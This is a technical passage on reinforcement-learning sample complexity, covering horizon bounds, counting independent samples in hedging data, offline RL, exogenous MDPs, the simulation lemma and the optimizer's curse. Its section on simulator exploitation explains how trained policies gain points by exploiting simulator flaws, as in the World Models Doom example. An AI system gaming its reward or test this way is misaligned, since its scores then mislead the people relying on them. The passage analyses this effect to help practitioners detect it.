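Rewards here lie between 0 and 1 per step, and "order" leaves out constants and logarithms. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, had earlier proved matching upper and lower bounds for estimating the best policy's Q values. The total number of samples grows in proportion to S, although a full table of transition probabilities has S² × A entries. A learner can therefore find a good policy before it has an accurate model.

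The cube comes from how errors add up over the effective horizon, H = 1/(1 − γ). After N samples of each pair, the estimated value of the next state has an error of about σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of value across the possible next states. These errors add up over H steps, so the total error depends on the sum of the σ's. The squares of the σ's along an episode add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most about H², so the σ's add up to at most about H^1.5. The total error is therefore at most about H^1.5/√N, which falls to ε when N reaches H³/ε². If σ were as large as H, the top of the range of values, at every step, the total error would be H²/√N and N would have to be of order H⁴/ε².

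The table applies the formula to a problem with 100 states and two actions.

| Discount γ | Effective horizon | Largest possible value | Time steps for an error of 1 point | Time steps for an error of 10% of the largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 200 million | 2 million |

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the samples needed by 1,000 if the learner must stay within one point of the optimal value. This is a much stricter requirement at the longer horizon, because one point is 10% of the largest possible value at γ = 0.9 but only 1% at γ = 0.99. If the allowed error stays at 10% of the largest possible value, the number of samples needed increases only tenfold.

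The lower bound comes from problems in which a small difference has a large effect over time. For example, suppose a machine earns one point per time step until it breaks down. With γ = 0.99, a setting with a 0.34% chance of breakdown per step has a value of about 75, and a setting with a 0.30% chance has a value of about 77. To get within one point of the best value, the learner has to choose the second setting. In 20,000 simulated steps with each, it can expect 68 breakdowns from the first and 60 from the second, but chance alone moves each count by about 8, which is as large as the expected difference. Chen and colleagues use pairs of settings like these to prove that no method can improve on the formula by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

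All these figures assume a simulator that can start from any state. A learner on a real system also has to reach the states it needs to sample. When the transition probabilities change between time steps, as they might between the morning and the close of a trading day, the learner has to sample each state-action pair separately at every step. The total number of samples then grows with the fourth power of the horizon.

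### Counting episodes instead of time steps

A longer episode also supplies more data, so the number of episodes does not grow with episode length. At 10% error, the table's 200,000 time steps for 10-step episodes and 2 million for 100-step episodes both come to 20,000 episodes.

This can hold without a simulator. Jiang and Agarwal conjectured in 2018 that, even with few states and actions, the number of episodes must grow as a power of the horizon. Wang and colleagues refuted this with a method that needs a number of episodes growing only as a power of the horizon's logarithm. Li, Wang and Yang then removed the dependence on the horizon altogether in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their method needs at most (S × A)^O(S) × log(1/δ)/ε⁵ episodes, where O(S) means some constant times S.

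The result holds only if rewards are never negative and add up to at most 1 per episode, however long it lasts. The dynamics must also stay the same throughout, so that experience from every time step applies to all the others. But the bound scales very poorly with everything except the horizon. With five states, two actions and ε = 0.1, it is at least 10 billion episodes if the unstated constant in the exponent is 1. An earlier bound that Li and colleagues cite, of order S × A/ε² + S² × A/ε, gives 1,500 for the same problem, multiplied by powers of logarithms, including the logarithm of the horizon. The older bound is probably far lower for any practical horizon.

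### Structure that removes the exponential

Learning in a large state space need not take many episodes if the policies under consideration differ in only a few ways. Jia and colleagues describe a class in which each policy takes action 1 in one particular state and action 0 everywhere else. There may be billions of states and as many policies, and the general formula would allow the number of episodes needed to reach 2ᴴ. But under these policies no episode contains more than one action 1, so 20 decisions can produce only 21 possible sequences. The class needs at most on the order of H³/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. A rule for when to sell a single asset is similar, because over 20 days the owner can sell on one of the days or never.

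Jia and colleagues' general measure, "spanning capacity", is the largest number of state-action pairs that policies in the class can reach at any one step of an environment without randomness. It is H + 1 in the example, and about Hᵏ if policies may take action 1 in up to k states. With a simulator, the number of samples needed scales with spanning capacity, apart from powers of H and the logarithm of |Π|. Without a simulator, a low spanning capacity isn't always enough to keep that number small, so they also need a further condition on the class.

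The dynamics can also reduce the number of samples needed. *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (Matni, Proutiere and colleagues, 2019) surveys results showing that this number grows only as a power of the number of state variables if the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise.

Other results assume that gradual improvement works. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Sherman, Koren and Mansour, 2025) studies classes in which any policy that small changes can't improve much is already close to the best in the class. The lock breaks this condition, because a policy with two wrong decisions is useless and no small change improves it. Sherman and colleagues prove that when the condition holds and the class also contains mixtures of its policies, several methods need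 only polynomially many samples, regardless of the number of states. They also measured the condition in several standard test environments and found reasonable values. This is some evidence that common benchmarks are unlike the lock, but a new task could still resemble it.

Expert help can also avoid the need for exponentially many samples. According to Li's thesis, if a learner can ask an expert for the Q value of any action, and its policy class contains the expert's policy, the number of samples it needs is polynomial in log |Π|, A and H. If the class doesn't contain the expert's policy, the learner may again need a number of samples proportional to the spanning capacity.

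### Why worst-case bounds do not predict the cost of a task

A lower bound of this kind means that every method needs that many samples on at least one problem in a family, though a typical problem may need fewer. Cart-pole allows 2⁵⁰⁰ sequences of pushes, yet Zakka and colleagues trained on such control tasks for only millions of time steps. The general bound does not take into account that many different sequences keep the pole up, that rewards come at every step, and that nearby angles call for similar pushes.

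Constant factors are another reason for caution. The table gives a million samples of each state-action pair for an error of one point at γ = 0.99. But Chen and colleagues' proof of the lower bound includes a factor of 1/4,096, so for this problem it rules out only methods that use fewer than about 950 samples per pair. The formula is reliable for how the number of samples needed grows in the hardest cases as the horizon lengthens or the allowed error shrinks, but not for planning how many samples to collect.

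The number of samples needed also depends on what the learner knows at the start. Li's thesis describes environments with a simple underlying structure where a learner that has only a list of policies still needs exponentially many samples. Methods that estimate values can exploit the same kind of structure if they start with a suitable class of value functions. Kakade instead accepts more restricted guarantees in return for a number of samples that is polynomial in the horizon.

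For a particular task, it is more useful to know how often the starting policy earns any reward, which a short trial can measure. A policy that makes each decision on the 20-step lock correctly with probability 0.9 opens it about once in eight episodes, compared with once in a million for random guessing. On a lock with 100 decisions, the same policy would succeed about once in 38,000 episodes. If only the complete sequence is rewarded, even a good starting policy can succeed too rarely to learn a long task.

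## Deciding how to use scarce real data

Before choosing a method, a practitioner should count the independent real samples available and compare that number with the number each method needs. Samples are independent when knowing one gives no information about the others. Most datasets contain far fewer independent samples than rows.

### Counting independent samples

An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price. A bank that has sold one can hedge it by trading the asset to offset changes in the option's value. *Deep Hedging* (Wiese, Bai and colleagues, 2019) used 2,257 days of prices for options on the EURO STOXX 50 share index. Suppose a bank trains a policy on a record of this length to hedge options lasting 20 trading days. Each day is one time step and each option's life is one episode, so the record divides into 112 separate episodes, or only 18 if the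 options last 120 days.

The bank could start an episode on every day instead of every twentieth day. That would give 2,238 episodes, but neighboring ones would share 19 of their 20 days. If daily returns are independent, the average returns of two windows of W days that start h days apart have a correlation of

max(W − h, 0) / W

as *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) shows. For 20-day windows one day apart, this is 0.95. Adding up the correlations between all the windows shows that 2,238 overlapping ones measure the average return about as precisely as 112 separate ones.

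Overlap adds more information about some other quantities, such as how widely returns vary. *Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under overlapping scenarios* (Aichele, Cialenco and colleagues, 2026) studies how banks estimate risk from a year of overlapping ten-day windows. The 250 windows contain roughly 25 independent blocks, but if returns follow a normal distribution, the windows provide as much information as about 57 independent observations.

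They also found that overlapping windows make expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases (here the worst 2.5%), look smaller than it is. On market data, switching to overlapping windows roughly doubled the median of a coverage measure that should equal 2.5%, so the estimated capital covered real losses less well. A hedging policy tested on overlapping episodes could look too safe for the same reason.

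Adding more assets also helps less than it seems, because their prices move together. If every pair among N assets has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as the average of N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent assets. With ρ = 0.3, a hundred stocks provide about as much information as three independent ones.

A robot that makes 50 decisions a second records 500 time steps in ten seconds, each nearly the same as the one before. Episodes that start from random positions are much closer to independent. But even a thousand episodes on one robot provide little information about how a second robot might differ.

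### How many samples RL from scratch needs

NVIDIA's *The Challenges of Reinforcement Learning*, a lesson on robot training, gives 10 million to 1 billion samples as the typical range for a single training run, and adds that tuning a policy may take dozens of runs. At one sample per trading day, 10 million samples would take about 40,000 years to collect. A robot making 50 decisions a second could collect 10 million samples in 56 hours, but a billion would take 231 days without a pause.

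Methods that reuse old experience need less data, but Zakka and colleagues still gave SAC 5 million time steps, about 2,200 times the length of the option record. *Multi-Asset Spot and Option Market Simulation* (Wiese, Wood and colleagues, 2021) concludes that ten years of daily data is too little to train RL without overfitting, meaning that the policy would do well on the recorded days and badly on new ones.

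RL from scratch on real samples is therefore impossible for the bank and barely possible for the robot. Even when there is enough time, a robot's erratic early behavior can endanger people and damage expensive equipment, NVIDIA warns. The main advantage of training on the real system is that it avoids simulator error. It is most attractive for tasks with short episodes, automatic resets and harmless failures, or for the last stage of training a policy that already works fairly well.

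### Imitating an expert

If an expert can already do the task, a few thousand recorded decisions may be enough to copy the expert closely. The difficulty is compounding error, in which one mistake leads to unfamiliar states, which lead to more mistakes.

In the cart-pole task, suppose the copied policy disagrees with the expert once in 10,000 decisions, and in the worst case a single disagreement loses every later point. If the chance of a mistake at each step is ε, the average loss over H steps is about εH²/2 while mistakes are rare. That is about 12 points for 500 decisions and about 50 for 1,000. If the learner could recover from each mistake after losing one point, the average losses would be only 0.05 and 0.1 points.

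Recording more of the expert's episodes reduces ε but adds few examples of how to recover from mistakes. It usually helps more to let the learner act, record the states it reaches, and ask the expert what to do there. The expert must be available to answer during training, and someone must keep the learner from doing damage in the meantime. Imitation alone also doesn't train the learner to do better than the expert, so a bank that copies its current hedging rule should expect about the same costs as before.

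### Offline RL on logged data

Offline RL learns from a fixed log of states, actions and rewards, without collecting new data. Because the log includes rewards, the learner can identify which recorded decisions worked best and combine them into a policy better than the one that produced the log.

The log must cover the situations that the new policy will create. If the old controller always pushed the cart toward the side the pole leaned to, the log contains no information about pushing the other way. Coverage is harder to get over long horizons, as with the combination lock. If the old policy chose the same action as the new one 90% of the time, only 0.5% of its 50-decision episodes would match the new policy throughout.

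Picking the action with the highest estimated value makes this worse. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, but each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest estimate will average about 1.5 points. Rarely tried actions have the largest errors, so the program tends to choose those actions. In ordinary RL it would try such an action and correct the estimate, but in offline RL it can't because it has only the log. Many offline methods therefore keep the new policy close to the actions in the log, which also limits how much it can improve.

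A model fitted to the log has the same problem. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025) describes a retailer that wants to predict how its warehouses will fill orders under a new rule for placing stock. The new rule would produce combinations of stock and orders unlike those in the historical data, so a model trained on those data might predict badly.

### When actions do not affect the outside process

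Some problems have no shortage of coverage. Suppose a shop restocks to a target level every morning and demand on three days is 5, 3 and 8 units. Each sale earns 3 points and each unsold unit costs 1 point per night. A target of 6 would have earned 38 points, a target of 8 would have earned 40, and a target of 10 would have earned 34. The owner can calculate all three results from the same record of demand, whatever the shop actually stocked, because demand did not depend on the stock.

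Researchers call this an exogenous MDP. Its state has an outside part ξ, such as demand, which actions cannot influence, and an inside part x, such as stock, which follows a known rule:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, aₜ, ξₜ₊₁)

The reward must also follow a known rule. The program can then replay a recorded sequence of ξ, calculate what any policy would have done to x, and add up the rewards. Each recorded sequence tests every policy once, as a trajectory tree does, but without simulating every branch.

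Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, point out that the learner does not need to explore in such problems and that the logged data have no gaps in coverage. Engineers can also choose settings by testing on held-out paths, as they would in supervised learning.

Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, prove a corresponding bound for a retailer. They treat the whole history of one product as a single sample and assume that products are independent. For n products, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured value of every policy in a finite class Π differs from its true value by at most

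H (R_max − R_min) √( ln(2|Π|/δ) / 2n )

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. The number of policies appears only inside a logarithm, as in the supervised bound, and the exponential cost that general RL can face is gone.

The table gives the largest error under the bound for δ = 0.05, as a percentage of the range H(R_max − R_min).

| Independent paths | Choosing among 10 policies | Choosing among a million policies |
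|---|---|---|
| 112 (the bank's 20-day episodes) | 16% | 28% |
| 80,000 (the products in Madeka and colleagues' data) | 0.6% | 1% |

If the bank's trades don't move prices, it can score a million hedging policies on its 112 episodes, but the one that scores best may have been lucky. The errors in practice are usually smaller than the bound, and the retailer's 1% is optimistic because a recession or a holiday affects many products together. Still, the bank lacks enough independent price paths, and more trial and error on the same paths would not help.

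*Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner in these problems can always take the action that currently looks best. When the outside process has |Ξ| possible states, the total reward lost over K episodes, compared with the best policy, is at most of order H²|Ξ|√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on the average loss per episode therefore halves each time the number of episodes quadruples, and it does not depend on the number of inside states or actions. But if the rule for x or for the reward is unknown, the same approach can lose a fixed amount per episode forever.

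### Getting the benefit of replay

Ordinary RL methods make poor use of this structure because they have to learn by trial and error that their actions never affect the outside process. Sinclair and colleagues give the example of a sailor who must choose between two routes before knowing the wind. In an east wind, which blows 49% of the time, route 1 takes 100 units of time and route 2 takes 1. In a west wind, route 1 takes 50 and route 2 takes 51. An ordinary learner records only the duration of the route it sailed, so it needs many trips on both. A learner given a model of how the wind affects each route can calculate both durations from each day's wind.

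It should then compare the averages, which are 74.5 for route 1 and 26.5 for the other route. Copying whichever route turned out faster each day would be a mistake because it would favor route 1, which is faster on 51% of days but only by 1 unit. Sinclair and colleagues' method, hindsight learning, therefore trains the policy on scores averaged over many recorded paths. To produce the scores, a planner looks at the rest of each path and calculates the best total still possible after each action.

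Sinclair and colleagues tested hindsight learning on assigning virtual machines, which are rented shares of a computer, to physical servers. In a simplified simulation that replayed real requests, their best method kept an average of 4.33 fewer servers running than a standard rule. Three ordinary RL methods kept 0.5 to 0.64 more running than the rule. But hindsight learning can overestimate what is possible because its planner uses information about the future. Sinclair and colleagues prove that in some problems this overestimate produces a policy whose loss grows in proportion to the horizon.

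Another approach is to differentiate through the whole replay to find how each weight in the policy affects the total reward. This works if the reward changes smoothly with the size of each order. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) explains that differentiation gives the gradient directly, so the learner does not have to infer it from random trials as REINFORCE does.

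Madeka and colleagues trained a policy this way on 104 weeks of records. In a replay of 19 later weeks, it earned 79% of what a planner with perfect foresight would have earned, compared with 65% for a classical ordering rule. They then tested it in a randomized trial on 10,000 real products for 26 weeks. It held about 12% less stock than the company's existing system, plus or minus 6 percentage points, with no detectable change in revenue. The trial is much better evidence than a replay alone, because the replay relied on assumptions such as suppliers always delivering the full order.

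Records of the outside process can be incomplete in ways that depend on the old policy. When a product sells out, the record shows how many units the shop sold but not how many more customers wanted. Madeka and colleagues estimate this missing demand from how many people viewed the product's web page while it was out of stock. Using these estimates adds a term to their bound that is proportional to the estimation error and does not shrink as the number of products grows.

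In finance, the outside process is usually the market price. Bai, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications*, consider replay reasonable for most studies of portfolio management, which assume that trades have little effect on prices and update holdings by ordinary accounting. They question why some of these studies use algorithms designed for exploration when replay makes exploration unnecessary. Replay is harder to justify for orders large enough to move prices, though Bai and colleagues note that many studies of such orders ignore this effect.

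### Why fitting a model can save data

When actions do affect the system, a practitioner can use the real data to fit a model and then train or plan in it. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard problem in control engineering, shows how much this can save. Its state changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ

where xₜ is a list of n_x state variables, uₜ is a list of n_u control inputs (the action), wₜ is random noise, and A and B are tables of fixed numbers. The controller tries to minimize the expected sum of the costs xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ. The first term penalizes being far from the target state, the second penalizes large inputs, and the designer chooses Q and R. A pole that is nearly upright on a cart approximately follows such an equation, with four state variables and one input. If A and B are known, Matni and colleagues show that the best input is a fixed linear function of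 the state at each step, which a program can calculate by working backward from the end.

*The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2019) compares two ways to learn a controller when A and B are unknown. The model-based method applies random inputs for N episodes, fits A and B by least squares, and calculates the best controller for the fitted system. The model-free method, REINFORCE, adds noise to its inputs and adjusts the controller according to the resulting costs.

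The table compares the methods by excess cost, which is how much more the learned controller costs on average than the best one. It shows how excess cost scales, leaving out constants, where H is the horizon. The last column gives each method's excess cost relative to the fitted model's when n_x = 10 and H = 20.

| Method | Excess cost after N episodes | Relative to fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | At most n_x·n_u / N | 1 |
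| Policy gradient, exact advantage known | At least n_x·n_u² / N | n_u |
| Policy gradient, exact value function as baseline | At least H·n_u·n_x² / N | 200 |
| Policy gradient, simple baseline | At least H²·n_u·n_x³ / N | 40,000 |

Because excess cost is proportional to 1/N, the last column also compares the number of episodes needed for equal performance. If the fitted model needed 100 episodes, policy gradient would need about 20,000 with the value function as a baseline and 4 million with the simple baseline, again ignoring constants.

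The fitted model makes better use of each episode. Every time step shows which state followed a given state and input, so a 20-step episode with ten state variables gives the regression 200 measured numbers. Policy gradient learns only from the episode's costs, which mix the effects of many noisy inputs. Knowing the exact advantage of every action removes most of this noise, but calculating it requires the dynamics, which the learner is assumed not to know. The exact value function also requires the dynamics, so a practical method that estimates the value function could do worse than the table suggests.

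Tu and Recht also prove that, in the family of systems they studied, no method can improve on the fitted model's dependence on n_x and n_u by more than a constant factor when n_u is at most half of n_x. But the rates in the table rest on special assumptions:

- Inputs cost nothing (R = 0), and all state variables count equally (Q is the identity matrix).
- The system is stable without control, and the inputs can cancel the predictable part of the next state completely.
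- The rates describe what happens as N becomes very large while the horizon stays fixed, and policy gradient uses one particular schedule of step sizes.
- A and B come from a restricted family of matrices.

The fitted model also has exactly the right form, because the true system is linear. If a robot's joints stick or its feet slip, a linear model will stay wrong however many episodes the engineer collects. Tu and Recht mention the common view that model-free methods need more samples but often perform better in the end, because they don't have this kind of bias. The ratios of 200 and 40,000 are therefore a reason to fit a model when its form is known or real data are very scarce, but they don't predict the savings on a robot.

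A practitioner can also model only part of the system. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) replays real demand, prices and delivery times for a retailer, and approximates only how stock responds to the retailer's orders. This confines the simulator's errors to that response.

### Choosing a method

A team can also combine these methods. For example, it can train a starting policy by imitation, improve it with RL in a fitted simulator, and keep the remaining real episodes for testing.

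| What is available | Method to try first | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Millions of real time steps that are quick, cheap and safe to collect | RL on the real system | Resets, wear and the cost of early mistakes |
| An expert whose performance is good enough | Imitation, with expert advice on states the learner reaches | Errors that compound over long episodes |
| A large log of varied actions, but no chance to experiment | Offline RL | Actions and states missing from the log |
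| Records of an outside process that actions do not affect, with known rules for everything else | Replay of historical data | The number of independent paths |
| Limited data from a system that responds to actions in a way that equations or a fitted model can describe | A simulator, fitted to the real data | Simulator error |
| Few independent samples, no expert and no credible model | The existing rule, while collecting more data | Slow improvement |

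## How errors in a simulator become errors in a policy

A simulator can predict almost every time step correctly and still be badly wrong about a whole episode. Suppose a machine earns one point per time step while it runs and has a 0.5% chance of breaking down permanently at each step, but its simulator leaves out breakdowns. While the machine is running, the simulator predicts the next state correctly 99.5% of the time. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the expected discounted return from running the machine is 100 points in the simulator but only about 67 in reality.

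### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved a general limit on this kind of error, which researchers now call the simulation lemma. Their learner built a model while it explored, and they needed to know how many visits to a state would make the model accurate enough to plan with. Their version limits the error in each transition probability separately. The form in common use today, which Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, also derive, limits the total absolute difference between the real probabilities P and the simulated probabilities P̂:

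Σ |P(s′ ∣ s, a) − P̂(s′ ∣ s, a)| ≤ ε, for every state s and action a

The sum covers all possible next states s′. In the machine's simulator, the probability of a breakdown is 0.5 percentage points too low and the probability of normal running is 0.5 points too high, so ε = 0.01.

Now take any fixed policy, and let V(s) be its value from state s in reality and V̂(s) its value in the simulator. Rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and the simulator gets them right. Each value is the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. Subtracting one from the other cancels the rewards and leaves two sums:

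V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ (P − P̂) V(s′) + γ Σ P̂ (V(s′) − V̂(s′))

The first sum is the effect of an error at the current step. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the simulator can move at most ε/2 of the probability from good next states to bad ones, or the reverse. The best and worst states differ in value by at most R_max/(1 − γ), which limits this sum to εR_max/(2(1 − γ)).

The second sum carries back the errors from later steps. If D is the largest difference between V and V̂ in any state, this sum is at most D. Therefore

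D ≤ γεR_max / (2(1 − γ)) + γD

and solving for D gives the lemma:

D ≤ γεR_max / (2(1 − γ)²)

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), appears twice in the bound because a wrong next state can change every later reward, and the simulator can produce a wrong state at every step. As a share of the largest possible value, the bound is γε/(2(1 − γ)). With ε = 0.01, this is 4.5% at γ = 0.9 and 49.5% at γ = 0.99.

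Errors in the reward matter less than errors in the transitions. If the simulated reward is off by up to ε_R at each step, the bound grows by ε_R/(1 − γ), which has only one factor of the horizon. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a reward error of 0.01 adds 1% of the largest possible value to the bound, however long the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws the same contrast.

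### When the bound is loose

The derivation counts some errors more than once. After a simulated episode has gone wrong, it can't go wrong again in a way that costs the same points, but the recursion adds a new error at every step anyway. Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking how much the real and simulated distributions over states still overlap. At least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ of it remains after t steps. When the rewards are correct, the largest possible value error, again as a share of the largest possible value, is

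(γε/2) / (1 − γ + γε/2)

| Discount γ | Effective horizon | Usual bound for ε = 0.01 | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5% | 33.1% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 499.5% | 83.3% |

The usual bound is nearly exact for short horizons but uninformative for very long ones. The machine with the missing breakdowns has exactly the error in the last column, so nobody can improve on the bound in that column without knowing more than ε and γ.

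Usually an engineer does know more. Lecture slides by Jamieson for a University of Washington course state the lemma as an equation instead of a limit. In the notation used here, a policy's value error from its starting state s₀ is

V(s₀) − V̂(s₀) = E[ γg₀ + γ²g₁ + γ³g₂ + … ]

where gₜ is the sum Σ (P − P̂) V(s′) at the state and action that the simulated episode reaches at step t. An error therefore counts only if the policy reaches it, and only if it changes the average value of the next state. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly, but it gives every policy the correct value. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel in the equation, whereas the lemma adds up their sizes.

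The lemma is especially loose when the simulator is only slightly wrong. Suppose the real and simulated poles both move deterministically, and the simulator puts the pole 0.001° from where it really goes. The simulated distribution then gives zero probability to the state that actually occurs, so ε is 2, its maximum, just as it would be if the simulator had put the pole on the floor.

A better measure for such systems is the distance d between the real and simulated next states. If the policy's real value changes by at most L points per unit of distance, an error at one step costs at most Ld points, and the same recursion gives

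D ≤ γLd / (1 − γ)

This bound is useful only if L is small. When a tiny change in position decides whether a robot grips a cup or drops it, L is very large, and the bound guarantees little.

### The loss from using the simulator's best policy

So far the policy has been fixed. In practice, training searches many policies and returns one that scores well in the simulator. Let J(π) be the real value of policy π from the usual starting states, and Ĵ(π) its simulated value. Let π* be the policy with the highest real value among those the search considers, and π̂ the policy that training returns. The loss from using π̂ is

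J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The first and last brackets are value errors, so each is at most Δ, the largest value error of any policy considered. The middle bracket is at most the optimization error, which is how far π̂ falls short of the best possible score in the simulator. Therefore

loss ≤ optimization error + 2Δ

The factor of two arises because the simulator can score the best policy too low and another too high, each by up to Δ. With Δ = 5, a policy worth 80 points might score 75 in the simulator while one worth 71 scores 76. Even perfect optimization in the simulator would then select the second policy, which is worth 9 points less.

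With the simulation lemma's figures, this formula guarantees little over long horizons. With ε = 0.01 and perfect optimization, Lobel and Parr's bound allows a loss of up to 8.6% of the largest possible value at γ = 0.9 and up to 66% at γ = 0.99.

A simulator's errors can change which policy looks best only if they differ between policies. A simulator that overstates every policy's score by 20 points still ranks the policies correctly, although its predicted scores are too high. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that if the best policy's value exceeds the second-best's by more than twice the largest value error, picking the policy with the highest estimate always finds the best one. So a simulator that can't reliably choose between two similar controllers may still be accurate enough to reject a terrible one.

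### Why the winning policy looks too good

Optimization favors policies whose simulated values are too high, just as offline RL favors actions with overestimated values. For example, 1,000 policies might be equally good in reality, while their simulated values have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The policy with the highest simulated value would still almost certainly be overrated. According to the formulas in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, its simulated value would be about 3.2σ too high on average. With a million policies, it would be about 4.9σ too high.

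*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general effect. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased.

When the policies also differ in reality, selection costs real performance. Suppose their true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of τ. On average, the fraction of the winner's apparent lead over the typical policy that is real is

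τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With 1,000 policies and τ = 5 points, the best policy is about 16 points better than average. If σ is also 5 points, the policy that scores highest in the simulator appears to be 23 points better than average but is really about 11 points better. With a less accurate simulator, where σ is 15 points, the apparent lead rises to 51 points and the real lead falls to about 5.

Real policies do not have independent errors. If two controllers push the cart almost identically, the simulator will overrate both or underrate both, so a thousand small variations on one controller may amount to only a few independent trials. The 3.2σ figure therefore applies to a wide search across quite different policies.

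Errors in a simulator's settings produce the same effect. Suppose a robot's floor is equally likely to be rough or smooth. Policy A scores 100 on a rough floor and 60 on a smooth one, and policy B does the reverse, so each averages 80. An engineer who guesses one floor and trains on it will always get a policy that scores 100 in the simulator, 20 points more than either policy averages. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this difference the simulation optimization bias. It can't be negative, because the average of the best scores on each floor is never less than the best average score of any single policy. It appears even when the guesses about the floor are right on average.

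The size of the effect can vary widely, as tests outside robotics show. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) evaluated policies for choosing which cases should receive a limited treatment, using the same data that had produced the policies. The estimates were 6.9% too high on one dataset and 23.6% too high on an artificial one, but not too high on two others. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) compared prediction models on another decision problem. Two models moderately overestimated the value of the policies chosen using them, and a third, gradient boosting, overestimated it severely. Neither paper tested a simulator that runs forward in time, but the selection step is the same.

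### Simulator exploitation

In the examples above, the search finds overrated policies by luck. RL finds them more systematically, because it changes the policy a little at a time in whatever direction raises the simulated score. If a mistake in the simulator produces extra points, training will steer the policy toward that mistake. This is called simulator exploitation, where a policy scores well by relying on behavior that exists only in the simulator.

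In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate a version of the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs, and then trained a policy entirely inside the imitation. With the imitation's randomness turned almost off, the policy survived for an average of 2,086 time steps there but only 193 in the game itself, where a player acting at random survived for 210. Some policies had learned to move in ways that prevented the imitation's monsters from firing, and even made fireballs disappear as they formed. With more randomness, the best policy scored 918 in the imitation and 1,092 in the game, so a researcher who compared only the simulated scores would have chosen the first policy, even though it did far worse in the game.

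*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) warns that a policy can perform well in simulation just by exploiting modeling errors and unusual cases in the software, and that running such a policy on a robot can be dangerous. The paper identifies contact between objects as a frequent source of error. To save computing time, simulators use simplified rules for contact, which can produce forces that no real object would exert.

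A policy can exploit a simulator's errors even when the average error is low. Dann and colleagues point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. If the simulator wrongly awards a point on one transition in a thousand, a policy that visits all transitions equally often gains about 0.1 points from the flaw in 100 steps, while a policy that learns to repeat the faulty transition gains up to 100. Training produces the second policy, so the accuracy the engineer measured on behavior like the first policy's no longer applies.

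For this reason, some versions of the simulation lemma measure the simulator's average error on the recorded data, then add a term for how far the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* presents one such bound. Dann and colleagues go further and fit the simulator against an adversarial policy that searches for the simulator's largest value error.

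More simulated samples can't solve the problem, because they all come from the same wrong rules. They reduce only the noise in the estimate of each policy's simulated value. Suppose the simulator's errors in the policies' values have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the random variation in a single episode's score has a standard deviation of 20. The table shows how much the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good policies is overrated on average.

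| Simulated episodes per policy | Standard deviation of the total error | Average excess of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.1 points | 23 points |
| 1,600 | 5.02 points | 16.3 points |
| Unlimited | 5 points | 16.2 points |

The first hundredfold increase in samples removes nearly all the noise, and further increases help very little. Longer training can make the policy worse in reality, because it gives the search more time to find and exploit a flaw in the simulator. Testing the finished policy on new simulated episodes won't reveal the flaw, because those episodes contain it too.

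Refitting the model on resampled copies of the same data is an unreliable check. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* found that refitted models reproduced some of the original overestimate because they shared training data with the model used to choose the policy. For one type of model, the overestimate grew. An independent check needs real data that was not used to fit the simulator or choose the policy.

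### A control problem where moderate errors cost little

These bounds might suggest that a policy trained in a simulator will usually fail. In some control problems, however, a policy can perform almost perfectly with a noticeably wrong model. The simplest example has one state variable x, such as a machine's distance from its target position:

x′ = ax + u + w

Here x′ is the next state, u is the controller's input, w is random noise with variance σ_w², and a is a fixed number. The cost of each step is x². If the engineer knows a, the best input is u = −ax, which cancels the predictable part of the next state. Only the noise remains, so the average cost is σ_w².

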